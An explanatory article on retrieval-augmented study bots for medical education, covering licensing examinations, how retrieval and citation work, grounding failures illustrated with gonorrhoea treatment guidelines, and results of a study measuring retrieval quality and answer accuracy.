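# Retrieval-augmented generation for medical education: grounding failures, confident wrong answers and the safety of study bots

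## How a retrieval-augmented study bot works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way for a computer program to answer questions from a chosen set of documents. Software searches the documents for short passages relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which writes the answer. Medical students use RAG in bots that search a course's lecture slides, notebook programs that search files the students upload, and tools that search medical journals. Schools and companies build study tools this way because they hope for fewer invented facts and because students can read the passage behind an answer.

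Medical students already commonly study with chatbots, though there is no very good count of how many do. Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, surveyed US students in late 2024. Of the 177 who responded, 157 had used ChatGPT, and 96 of those had used it to prepare for examinations or quizzes. Only 14 of the 188 schools contacted agreed to pass the survey on, and the researchers estimate that about 2.3% of students at those schools replied, so the sample may lean towards keen users. Better data for the same months come from Sweden, where Bjurström, Lundkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Digital learning resource use among Swedish medical students*, surveyed students at all seven medical schools. About a fifth replied, 1,766 in all. Roughly 40% of them used generative AI at least once a week, and weekly use was much more common in the early, classroom-based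 semesters (55%) than in the clinical ones (30%). Both surveys are two years old, and the shares have probably risen since.

### The examinations students are studying for

Much of this work focuses on licensing examinations, which students must pass to practise medicine. American students sit the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). It began in 1992, according to the USMLE (2024) student brochure, and all 50 state medical boards accept it. It has three parts, called Steps. Step 1 tests the basic sciences, Step 2 CK ("clinical knowledge") tests the care of patients under supervision, and Step 3 tests practice without supervision. Students can take Step 1 and Step 2 CK in either order but must pass both before Step 3.

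British students take the Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA) at their own medical school, normally in the final year. It consists of a multiple-choice applied knowledge test and an assessment of clinical and professional skills, according to *Taking the MLA*, a guidance page from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors. A study bot is relevant mostly to the knowledge test. The Medical Schools Council works with UK schools on that test, and the figures below come from its *Frequently asked questions* and from the USMLE preparation page.

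| Examination | Multiple-choice questions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 1 | About 280 | One day, fourteen 30-minute blocks |
| USMLE Step 2 CK | About 316 | One day, sixteen 30-minute blocks |
| USMLE Step 3 | About 412, plus 13 or 14 simulated cases | Two days |
| UK applied knowledge test | 200 | Two papers of two hours, on successive days |

That works out at a minute and a half per question in Step 1 and 72 seconds in the UK test.

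The standard question in both countries gives a clinical vignette, a short description of a patient, followed by a list of options from which the candidate picks the one best answer. The other options may be partly right. In one sample from USMLE's *Step 2 CK Test Question Formats*, an 18-year-old reaches the emergency department about two hours after swallowing 20 to 30 tablets of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and the candidate must choose the next step besides measuring the drug in the blood. The answer is to give N-acetylcysteine, the antidote. Another option is gastric lavage, or washing out the stomach, which a half-prepared student could easily choose because doctors have used it for other poisonings. Some Step 2 CK questions come in linked sets, where the candidate cannot go back and change an earlier answer, and others require the candidate to interpret the abstract of a research paper.

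Neither of these examinations penalises a wrong guess more than a blank, and USMLE's *Step 1 Formats & Questions* tells candidates to guess if unsure. This is good advice for candidates, but a bot that tutors them should not guess when it is unsure. The Medical Schools Council explains that the UK assessment mainly tests well-established practice, and that recent changes, such as those to the asthma guidelines, may not directly affect the questions. A bot can therefore give an up-to-date answer that is of little help in the examination, although the student will need it on the wards soon afterwards.

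Researchers often test medical question-answering systems on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues collected from medical board examinations (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the USMLE, and other parts are in simplified and traditional Chinese. The best system they tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English test questions right. It used retrieval, with one component fetching documents and another reading them. Xie, Zhang and Xiao (2026) report in *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* that advanced language models now consistently pass licensing examinations.

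### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its answer one word-piece at a time. During training, the model predicts the next piece of existing text, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the prediction slightly. After many rounds, the parameters hold a great deal of grammar, style and fact, mixed together. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies also train their models further on examples of helpful answers, but this doesn't change how the models generate text.

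That loop doesn't look anything up. If the training text gave the usual dose of a common drug thousands of times, the likely continuation is also the correct one. For a rare drug whose dose appeared perhaps twice, the loop can still produce a number followed by "mg", and a wrong number reads as smoothly as the right one. A fabricated or unsupported statement like this is called a hallucination. Xie and colleagues point to references as a bad case, since studies of language models have found invented publications and wrong authors, titles and journals even where the answer itself was moderately accurate. The model can also be out of date, because its parameters stay fixed after training and don't reflect a guideline that changed the following month.

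RAG was developed to address these weaknesses. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, observed that language models store facts in their parameters but have a limited ability to retrieve them precisely. Tracing answers to their sources and updating a model's knowledge were also open problems. The researchers combined a language model with an external, searchable store of text and trained the combination on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. It generated more specific and more factual text than a strong model of the time that relied on its parameters alone.

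Most study tools now skip the joint training and give the fetched text to an already trained language model. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) writes ordinary text generation as y = f(x), where x is the input and y the output, and generation with retrieval as y = f(x, z), where z is the fetched passages. The model, f, is the same in both, so what it learned in training still shapes the answer alongside the passages.

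### The pipeline, step by step

Someone first chooses the documents that make up the corpus. If teachers or experts choose them for a stated purpose, the corpus is called curated. A school might include one term's lecture slides and handouts, or a set of national guidelines.

Software then cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and stores each one separately. A careless cut can reverse the meaning of a text. Suppose a slide headed "Contraindications" continues onto a second slide, and the cut falls between the two. The second passage is now a bare list of conditions, and nothing in it shows that patients with these conditions must not have the drug. Developers guard against this by overlapping neighbouring passages or copying the heading into each one. Diagrams and scanned pages also cause problems, because a slide that is mostly a picture may give the software almost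 no text to store.

Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, an ordered list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. This separate program is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, but their vectors lie close together. The tool does all this once, in advance. When a student types a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.

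The retriever can now rank the passages by how well they match the question. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, each with n numbers,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ, and ‖q‖ is the length of the vector, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²). A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths leaves direction as the only thing that counts. Many tools also run an ordinary keyword search next to this one, which helps with drug names and abbreviations.

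The tool takes the top k passages from the ranking, with k often between three and twenty, and puts them into the prompt, the full text that the language model receives. A typical prompt tells the model to answer only from the numbered passages, to cite the number after each claim, and to say so if the passages do not contain the answer. The passages and the student's question follow these instructions. The model writes its reply in the usual way, piece by piece, and the software turns the citation numbers into links.

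The links improve on a plain chatbot's references because each one leads to a document that exists. But in many tools, the model generates the citation number the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, and no separate step checks that the passage supports the claim. The instruction to use only the retrieved passages is also just text in the prompt, so it makes the model much more likely to stay within them but doesn't prevent it from using other information.

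### A worked example

A USMLE Step 1 sample question shows how the ranking can go wrong. A 27-year-old woman is planning a pregnancy and wants to lower the risk that her child will have a neural tube defect, a malformation of the brain or spinal cord. Her doctor should recommend a vitamin, and the candidate must identify the process in which that vitamin is a cofactor, or helper molecule. This takes two steps, from the defect to folic acid and from folic acid to the correct answer, the biosynthesis of nucleotides (the units of DNA).

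Imagine a tiny corpus of three passages:

- Passage A: Women planning a pregnancy should take folic acid, which lowers the risk of neural tube defects.
- Passage B: The neural tube closes in the fourth week after conception. Failure to close causes spina bifida or anencephaly.
- Passage C: Folate carries the one-carbon units that cells need to make purine nucleotides and thymidylate.

In a made-up example, an embedding has two numbers per text. The first measures how much the text concerns pregnancy and birth defects, and the second how much it concerns the chemistry of vitamins. (The numbers in a real vector have no such clear labels.) The question concerns both, but pregnancy more, so its vector is (4, 3), which has length 5.

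| Passage | Vector | Length | q · p | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, folic acid advice | (12, 5) | 13 | 63 | 63 / 65 = 0.97 |
| B, closure of the neural tube | (24, 7) | 25 | 117 | 117 / 125 = 0.94 |
| C, what folate does in the cell | (5, 12) | 13 | 56 | 56 / 65 = 0.86 |

With k set to 2, the language model receives passages A and B but not C, the only one that contains the answer. B doesn't help answer the question, but it scores well above C because it is about neural tube defects, as is most of the question. Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are in subject, so a passage can score highly without answering the question.

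The bot may well choose the right option anyway, because the biochemistry of folate appears often in a modern model's training data and the model can supply the missing step from its parameters. The student would then see a correct answer that cites passage A, which names the vitamin but doesn't mention nucleotides. With a more obscure fact, the step the model supplied could be wrong, and the student would still see an answer with a citation.

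Several changes would fix the example. Raising k to 3 would retrieve every passage, but a real corpus has thousands, and dozens of them might concern neural tube defects. If a lecturer had put the clinical advice and the biochemistry on one slide, a single passage would have contained both. Some newer tools let the language model read the first results and search again, and a second query such as "folic acid cofactor" would find passage C. Full vignettes are even harder to search with. In another USMLE sample question, an 82-year-old woman has fever and pain in the lower left abdomen, and the description also includes her blood pressure tablets, her father's stroke and a column of laboratory values. The right answer, diverticulitis, is among the options but does not appear in the description. A search on the whole text would have to find the right page despite the other details.

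### Three kinds of tool

The study bots that students use differ mainly in their corpus and who chose it. Some schools run bots that keep to a course's own materials, such as NeuroBot TA, which answers from the documents of a neuroscience course. *Medical schools assign students a new coach*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), describes others. At Johns Hopkins, first-year students can use PRISM, which turns the content of one course, Organ Systems Foundations of Medicine, into patient cases, lecture summaries and practice questions. At the University of California, San Francisco, a tool called Curate makes flash cards from lecture texts and students' own notes, and links to PDFs from the curriculum. The article does not explain how either tool was built, so they may rely on retrieval, extra training on school material, or both. It is clearer about the motive.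 Maunank Shah, a professor at Johns Hopkins, complains that students "go all over the place" on the internet for cases and practice questions that no one at the school has vetted.

A course bot fits a British student's examination fairly well, because the GMC tells students they don't need to learn anything beyond their own school's curriculum. The USMLE, however, is a national examination with its own content outline, and one course's slides will cover only part of it.

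The student assembles the corpus in a notebook tool. In the best-known example, Google's NotebookLM, the user uploads files and the program answers questions about them, links its claims to the sources and can generate summaries or quizzes. In *Medical Students’ Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman, 2026), students at Bristol loaded it with six teacher-written protocols for examining patients, though they could also have added their own files. That freedom is the main attraction, but if a student uploads only a classmate's old notes, the answers can be no better than those notes.

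Clinical search tools such as OpenEvidence search the medical literature, including journal articles and guidelines, and are intended for doctors treating patients. They give a student far wider coverage than any course bot can, along with references to published work. However, the retriever has to select from a vast number of passages, some of them outdated or in conflict with one another, and licensing examinations may leave out the newest evidence.

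Only a minority of students use each of these tools. *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, a diary study at Touro University's campuses in California and Nevada in spring 2025, found that AI took up 19% of study time, about 36 minutes of a three-hour session. ChatGPT appeared in 63 of 71 reports, NotebookLM in 6 and OpenEvidence in 5. The usual alternative to a RAG study bot is therefore a general chatbot rather than a textbook. General chatbots can now also search the web and cite what they find, so a student who asks ChatGPT about folic acid may already be using retrieval, but from sources that no teacher chose.

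## What it means for an answer to be grounded

An answer from a RAG tool is grounded if the fetched passages support every claim in it. A grounded answer can still be wrong, because the passages may be old, incomplete or mistaken. Finding out where a study bot went wrong means checking separately whether the passages are relevant, whether they are sufficient, whether the answer is grounded and whether it is correct.

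### Four definitions

Let Q be the question, C the set of fetched passages and A the bot's answer. Let N be the list of facts that any adequate answer to Q must contain.

- A passage in C is *relevant* if it contains at least one fact in N.
- C is *sufficient* if its passages together contain everything needed to answer Q.
- A is *grounded* if C supports every claim in A.
- A is *correct* if it agrees with current accepted medical knowledge, whatever C contains.

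In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) drew 1,924 "must-have statements" from expert answers to 200 medical queries. They counted a passage as relevant only if it contained information that at least one of those statements required. By this standard, a slide about a disease's symptoms isn't relevant to a question about its treatment, even though it is on topic.

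*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that context. "Plausible" means only that the answer is the right kind of thing, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. A passage can therefore be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. The researchers left truth out of the definition because a tool in use has no answer key. Passages fail the test if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born.

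Software can therefore estimate sufficiency and groundedness by comparing texts, but judging correctness requires a person or system with current medical knowledge.

### One infection, two regimens

Gonorrhoea, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection, is a useful example because the recommended treatment has changed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to recommend two drugs for uncomplicated cases: 250 mg of ceftriaxone by injection plus 1 g of azithromycin by mouth. *Adherence to CDC Recommendations for the Treatment of Uncomplicated Gonorrhea*, a CDC report by Weston, Workowski and colleagues (2018), lists that regimen as current.

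In December 2020 CDC raised its recommended ceftriaxone dose for gonorrhea from 250 mg to a single 500 mg injection and dropped azithromycin. *Update to CDC's Treatment Guidelines for Gonococcal Infection, 2020* (St. Cyr, Barbee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the share of US samples with reduced susceptibility to azithromycin had risen from 0.6% in 2013 to 4.6% in 2018. CDC was also concerned about the drug's effect on other bacteria in the body. The ceftriaxone dose went up because modelling suggested that the drug must stay above the concentration that stops the strain growing, and must do so for about 20 to 24 hours. A 250 mg injection doesn't reliably achieve that against less susceptible strains.

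CDC's quick reference page, *Gonorrhea / Adolescents and Adults*, lists the 500 mg regimen for people who weigh less than 150 kg and a 1 g dose for people who weigh 150 kg or more. Patients who may have chlamydia should also take doxycycline for seven days.

CDC no longer recommends the old regimen, though it would probably still cure most patients. CDC's *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* put the cure rate of a 250 mg injection above 99% for anogenital infections with the strains then circulating.

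Suppose a student asks a course bot what treatment CDC recommends for a 70 kg woman with gonorrhoea of the cervix and a negative chlamydia test. The correct answer is one 500 mg injection of ceftriaxone and nothing else. The table lists what the bot might fetch and what it might reply. "Old regimen" means 250 mg of ceftriaxone plus azithromycin, and "new regimen" means 500 mg of ceftriaxone alone.

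| Fetched passages | Bot's answer | Any relevant? | Sufficient? | Grounded? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide with new regimen | New regimen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slide with new regimen | Old regimen | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slide with old regimen | Old regimen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slide with old regimen | New regimen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both slides, undated | New regimen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
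| Both slides, undated | Old regimen | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Slide naming ceftriaxone, no dose | New regimen | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Slide naming ceftriaxone, no dose | Old regimen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slide on symptoms only | New regimen | No | No | No | Yes |
| Slide from before 2007 naming a fluoroquinolone | A fluoroquinolone | No | Yes | Yes | No |

When a lecturer's slide gives an outdated dose, a bot that repeats it is grounded but wrong. If the bot instead gives the current dose from its parameters, its answer is correct but ungrounded. This is better for the patient but awkward for the student, who will find a different dose on the slide after clicking the link and can't tell from the screen which to believe.

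The old slide still counts as relevant because it names the right drug. The fluoroquinolone slide answers the question completely but doesn't count as relevant, because CDC stopped recommending that class of antibiotic for gonorrhoea in 2007 and the slide contains none of the needed facts. The two undated slides fail on sufficiency because they contradict each other, although each supports an answer.

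An answer can have all four properties and still omit something important. "Ceftriaxone, by injection" is grounded in any of the ceftriaxone slides and agrees with current medicine, but a doctor couldn't write a prescription from it. Kim and colleagues scored completeness separately for this reason, checking each must-have statement against the response. They note that readers find omissions hard to spot because the rest of the answer is coherent.

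### Where grounding fails

A grounding failure is any break in the path from question to passage to supported claim. These breaks can occur at the following points, in the order the bot reaches them.

1. The corpus is wrong, outdated or silent. Old text is easy to pick up by accident. Kitsap Public Health's *Sexually Transmitted Diseases (STD) Treatment Guidelines*, a web page from a US county health department, has the old regimen under the heading "Key Updates", with no date. Even a careful source can mislead once software has cut it up: the report by Weston and colleagues describes the two-drug regimen in the present tense, and a passage taken from it may not carry the year 2018. The student sees a tidy answer with a link, and following the link confirms the answer. Only a date or a second source would raise a doubt. If the corpus has nothing on the subject, a good bot reports the gap,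 but a worse one fills it from its parameters and the reply looks like any other.

2. The retriever misses the right passage. The old and new slides share most of their words, so their vectors lie close together and the ranking may well put the old one on top. A student can open the passages that the bot cites but not the ones it failed to fetch. Sometimes the result is silly enough to notice. When Kim and colleagues tested a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever brought back passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and one of the models worked them into its reply. A superseded slide about the right disease looks perfectly normal.

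3. The passages are on topic but insufficient. On CDC's quick reference page, the 1 g dose for heavier patients is in a footnote. If the cut between passages removes that footnote, a bot that gets a question about a 160 kg patient has a passage on the right disease and the right drug without the right dose. The student sees "500 mg" and a link to CDC. A careful reader would notice that the linked line covers only people under 150 kg. A student revising the night before an examination would probably see the number and move on.

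4. The model ignores or misreads the passages. If it ignores the new slide and writes 250 mg, one click exposes the mismatch. Misreading is harder to catch. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study in which people had taken 400 mg. The study was about how the body handles the drug and did not address which dose is safe. A student who checks only whether the number appears in the source will find it there.

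5. The model adds a claim. Suppose the slide has the drug and dose, and the bot adds that the patient doesn't need a test to confirm the cure. That is right for an infection of the cervix, but CDC wants such a test 7 to 14 days after treatment when the infection is in the throat. The extra sentence reads just like its neighbours. A tool that puts a link after every sentence leaves a visible gap here, while a tool that puts one link at the end of the paragraph hides the problem.

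6. The citation points to the wrong place. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a bot that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The equivalent here is the right dose with a link to the slide on symptoms. Nothing looks amiss until the student clicks, but then the error is fairly obvious. An invented reference is easier still to catch, since there is nothing to open.

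A citation can also support an answer without being its source. For example, a model may write "500 mg" from its parameters and then cite the new slide because the number matches. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation "faithful" only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it, and by that standard up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

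A post-rationalised citation and a faithful one look identical to the student. The answer is grounded in both cases, and the student is not harmed while the guidance stays the same. When the guidance changes, teachers replace the slide and expect the bot's answers to change too, but the bot may keep giving the dose it learned in training. A school could test for this by changing the dose in a copy of the slide and asking the question again.

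### When the examination key lags behind practice

In 2010, CDC recommended treating gonorrhea with ceftriaxone plus either azithromycin or doxycycline. Its 2015 guidelines recommended only azithromycin as the second drug. In December 2020 it brought doxycycline back, but only to treat possible chlamydia. If exam questions had followed CDC guidance throughout, "ceftriaxone plus doxycycline" for a patient with gonorrhea and possible chlamydia would have been correct in 2011, wrong in 2016 and correct again in 2021.

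Question writers don't always update their questions as soon as guidelines change, and old practice questions stay in circulation for years. If a question bank still lists the old regimen as correct, a bot that answers "500 mg of ceftriaxone alone" from an up-to-date slide is grounded and correct but gets marked wrong. Joren and colleagues found the same problem in general-knowledge tests, where their grading marked some answers wrong because the answer key conflicted with the source, even though the passages were sufficient. The MedQA questions came out a few months before the CDC's change, so any of them on this treatment would have an outdated key.

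The student needs to know both what CDC recommends now and which option the examiners will credit. The second depends on when the question was written. A helpful bot would give the current regimen and add that questions from before 2021 may expect two drugs. Defining "correct" as "matches the key" would make scoring simpler, but an outdated dose would then count as correct, and the student might use it on the wards.

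It is hard to judge how much this matters in the real examination. The Medical Schools Council's remark that recent changes may not directly affect UK questions concerns new guidance, and the gonorrhoea change is six years old. An outdated answer key is therefore probably more likely now in recycled practice material than in the examination itself. The recommended treatment could also change again. Gesund.at's *Neue Antibiotika gegen Gonorrhoe* (2025) reported that US regulators had approved two new antibiotics for the infection, gepotidacin and zoliflodacin. Approval gives the CDC more options but doesn't by itself change its first-line recommendation.

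### When two sound sources disagree

A British student who learns the CDC dose will get the question wrong for a different reason. In the UK the first-line treatment is 1 g of ceftriaxone alone, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *GRASP report*, which tracks drug-resistant gonorrhoea. The World Health Organization (WHO) also suggests 1 g, but recommends basing treatment on national or local resistance data where they exist. These sources are all respectable, and a clinical search tool could fetch any of them.

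Much of this conflict disappears once the question names a country. Joren and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks what sport Mia plays and the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count those passages as sufficient because they contain the answer for whichever Mia the person meant. By the same reasoning, the US and UK guidelines together are sufficient as long as each passage keeps its country label, and the bot can give both doses. Without the labels, the passages contradict each other. A bot that tells a student in Leeds "500 mg" and links to the CDC has given a grounded answer, but it is the US dose rather than the UK one.

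A country's national guideline may conflict with the European one. The European guideline of 2020 pairs 1 g of ceftriaxone with 2 g of azithromycin when the strain's susceptibility is unknown, as Tanasov, Pastuszczak and Tiplica (2025) explain in *Gonorrhea Management in High‐, Limited‐ and No‐Resource Settings*, while the national guidelines in the UK and Germany prefer ceftriaxone alone. Azithromycin resistance is a main argument for dropping the second drug, and in the same review 68% of the Portuguese samples were resistant, against about 4% of the American ones. When guidelines conflict, "current accepted medical knowledge" contains more than one regimen, and an answer is correct only if it names the body whose recommendation it gives. A bot that presents one guideline's regimen as the treatment for gonorrhoea can have a supporting passage for every word and still leave the student unaware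 that experts disagree.

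## Whether the bot finds and uses the right passages

The few examples above can't show how common grounding failures are. To measure this, Kim and colleagues, led from Yale School of Medicine, ran 200 medical questions through a RAG pipeline. People with medical training judged what the retriever fetched, what the model cited and what ended up in the answer. The team first posted the work in November 2025 and has since extended it to newer models.

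### How the evaluation worked

Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and the other half came from MedBullets, a set of practice questions for USMLE Steps 2 and 3. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, each answered every question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers.

The researchers surveyed 35 published medical RAG studies and built a typical pipeline, which they call conventional RAG. A retriever designed for biomedical text searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and a large set of guidelines. It used the question exactly as written as the search query and passed the top 16 passages to the model.

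The evaluation used the must-have statements introduced earlier, which physicians had already marked as essential for the patient questions. For the licensing-style questions, GPT-4o split each expert-written explanation into single facts and picked the essential ones. A medical student checked its picks on seven questions and agreed with 81% of them. For the licensing half, the coverage figures below therefore depend partly on a language model's judgment of what is essential.

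Each question had nearly ten must-have statements. Nine medical students compared each statement with each of the 16 passages, which alone took 30,784 judgements, and traced the references in the answers back to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the claims in the answers were true and whether the answers included the must-have statements. They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. The 18 annotators, all described as experts although half were still students, made 80,482 judgements in total.

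Second raters repeated a sample of the ratings. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.76 for the passages but only 0.51 for the truth of statements. The findings on retrieval are therefore more reliable than those on factual errors.

### Three measures of a search

Kim and colleagues scored the retriever with three numbers, where k is how many of the top-ranked passages count.

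- *Precision@k* is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. Partial support for one must-have statement is enough.
- *Miss@k* is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant.
- *Coverage@k* is the share of a question's must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports.

In this made-up count, k is 4. The first question is the one about gonorrhoea treatment, which has four must-have facts: the drug is ceftriaxone, the dose is 500 mg, one injection is enough, and a patient without chlamydia needs no second drug. The second is the vignette of the 82-year-old woman with diverticulitis.

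| Rank | Passage fetched for gonorrhoea | Facts supported | Passage fetched for the vignette | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symptoms | None | Blood pressure tablets | None |
| 2 | Ceftriaxone, no dose | Drug | Family history of stroke | None |
| 3 | Laboratory tests | None | Blood pressure targets | None |
| 4 | One 500 mg injection of ceftriaxone | Drug, dose, one injection | Fever in old age | None |

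For gonorrhoea, two of the four passages are relevant (50%) and they cover three of the four facts (75%). For the vignette, both figures are zero. Averaged over the two questions, Precision@4 is 25% and Coverage@4 is 37.5%. Miss@4 is 50%, because the search found nothing useful for one of the two questions.

Stopping at the third passage would reduce coverage of the gonorrhoea facts to one in four. This is why developers like to retrieve many passages (a large k), though each extra passage may be irrelevant.

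### Most fetched passages did not help

With 16 passages per question, the retriever performed as follows.

| | Patient questions | Licensing-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Miss@16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage@16 | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The precision figure is less worrying than it sounds, because about three and a half of the 16 passages were useful and one good passage can be enough. Low coverage is a bigger concern. For a licensing-style question, the passages supported little more than a quarter of the facts the model needed, and for over a third of these questions none of the passages were useful. Fetching more passages raised coverage slowly and brought in more irrelevant text.

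Licensing-style questions fared worse, probably because the retriever ranks passages by their resemblance to the question. The evidence needed to answer a vignette is often a finding that distinguishes one diagnosis from another, and a passage about that finding may not resemble the patient's story. The passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy were an extreme case of the same weakness, and Llama-3.1-8B was the model that used them.

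A more common and less visible failure is retrieving a passage about a look-alike disease. In *Ruling Out to Rule In*, a separate South Korean study, Byeolhee Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how retrievers favour conditions that match a patient's surface features but are clinically distinct, particularly when the corpus has more text about the look-alike. A student would find nothing odd about such a passage, since it describes much the same symptoms.

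These rates won't carry over directly to a course bot. A bot that searches a few hundred lecture slides can't retrieve a page about a comic-book villain, and the lecturer has already left out most irrelevant material. But the slides may not contain the fact a student needs. Kim and colleagues tested only a single search per question and left out commercial tools such as OpenEvidence. The single-search design is common, but a tool that searches several times could do better.

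### What the models cited

After retrieval, the model has to pick the useful passages. Among answers with at least one usable reference, GPT-4o gave 4.9 references on average and Llama-3.1-8B gave 4.5. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, compared with 43.0% for Llama.

Both models did better than a random draw, which would have been right about 22% of the time, but most of their citations still led to passages without any must-have fact. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited only 27.4%. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have facts, compared with 40.7% for all the passages it was given, so a student who opens every link sees less support than the model had.

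Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the fetched passages. The researchers searched for a subset of these by title, author and source, and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. If that subset was typical, about one in 70 of all GPT-4o's references was unverifiable, compared with roughly one in four of Llama's.

Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were more often false, though the difference varied by model. With Llama, 94.0% of statements that cited a relevant passage were true, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. With GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. GPT-4o could probably have produced most of these facts without the passages, so its statements were usually true even when the citation was irrelevant, but readers couldn't use those citations to check them. The ibuprofen answer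 described earlier had both a doubtful claim and a useless citation.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Retrieval made the finished answers slightly worse. The share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share containing every must-have fact also fell, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama. On all 308 MedBullets questions, GPT-4o chose the right option 71.1% of the time without retrieval and 70.5% with it, while Llama dropped from 49.4% to 45.8%.

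GPT-4o's six-point fall amounts to only 12 answers out of 200, and a single false statement is enough to fail an answer. Counted by statement, its factuality fell by only 1.6 points. Raters agreed only moderately on what was true, so the safest reading is that this pipeline did not make answers more factual and may have made them less so.

Kim and colleagues grouped the must-have facts by what had happened to the evidence for each one, then compared how fully each model covered the same facts with and without retrieval. A fully covered fact scored 1 and a partly covered one 0.5.

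| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Fetched but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not fetched | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the retriever failed to find a fact, the models left out information they had included when answering from memory. Llama lost more than seven points this way. One likely reason is that a model given 16 passages writes about what is in them. A student asking about a drug could get an answer that follows the retrieved passages closely but omits a contraindication the same model would have mentioned without them.

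The top row needs some caution because a model that includes a fact will often cite the passage it came from, so the "fetched and cited" group partly selects for facts that made it into the answer. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, because retrieval finished before the model wrote anything.

### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two weak stages with methods that already existed, and called the combination enhanced RAG.

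The first repair is to have the model answer the question from its parameters, reasoning step by step, and then search with that reasoning instead of the question. In the folic acid example, the model would write something about folate and nucleotide synthesis, and a search with those words would find passage C.

The second repair is a filter, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained on their own 3,200 question-passage pairs to answer yes or no to whether a passage contains supporting evidence. It screens the top 256 passages and gives the answering model the highest-ranked ones it accepts. If it accepts none, the answering model works without passages.

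They tested the result on 2,374 questions from five public sets, including MedQA, and 1,278 published case challenges from the JAMA family of journals, none of which had been used to build it. The accuracy figures below are for the five public sets, with the models ordered by their accuracy without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
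| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

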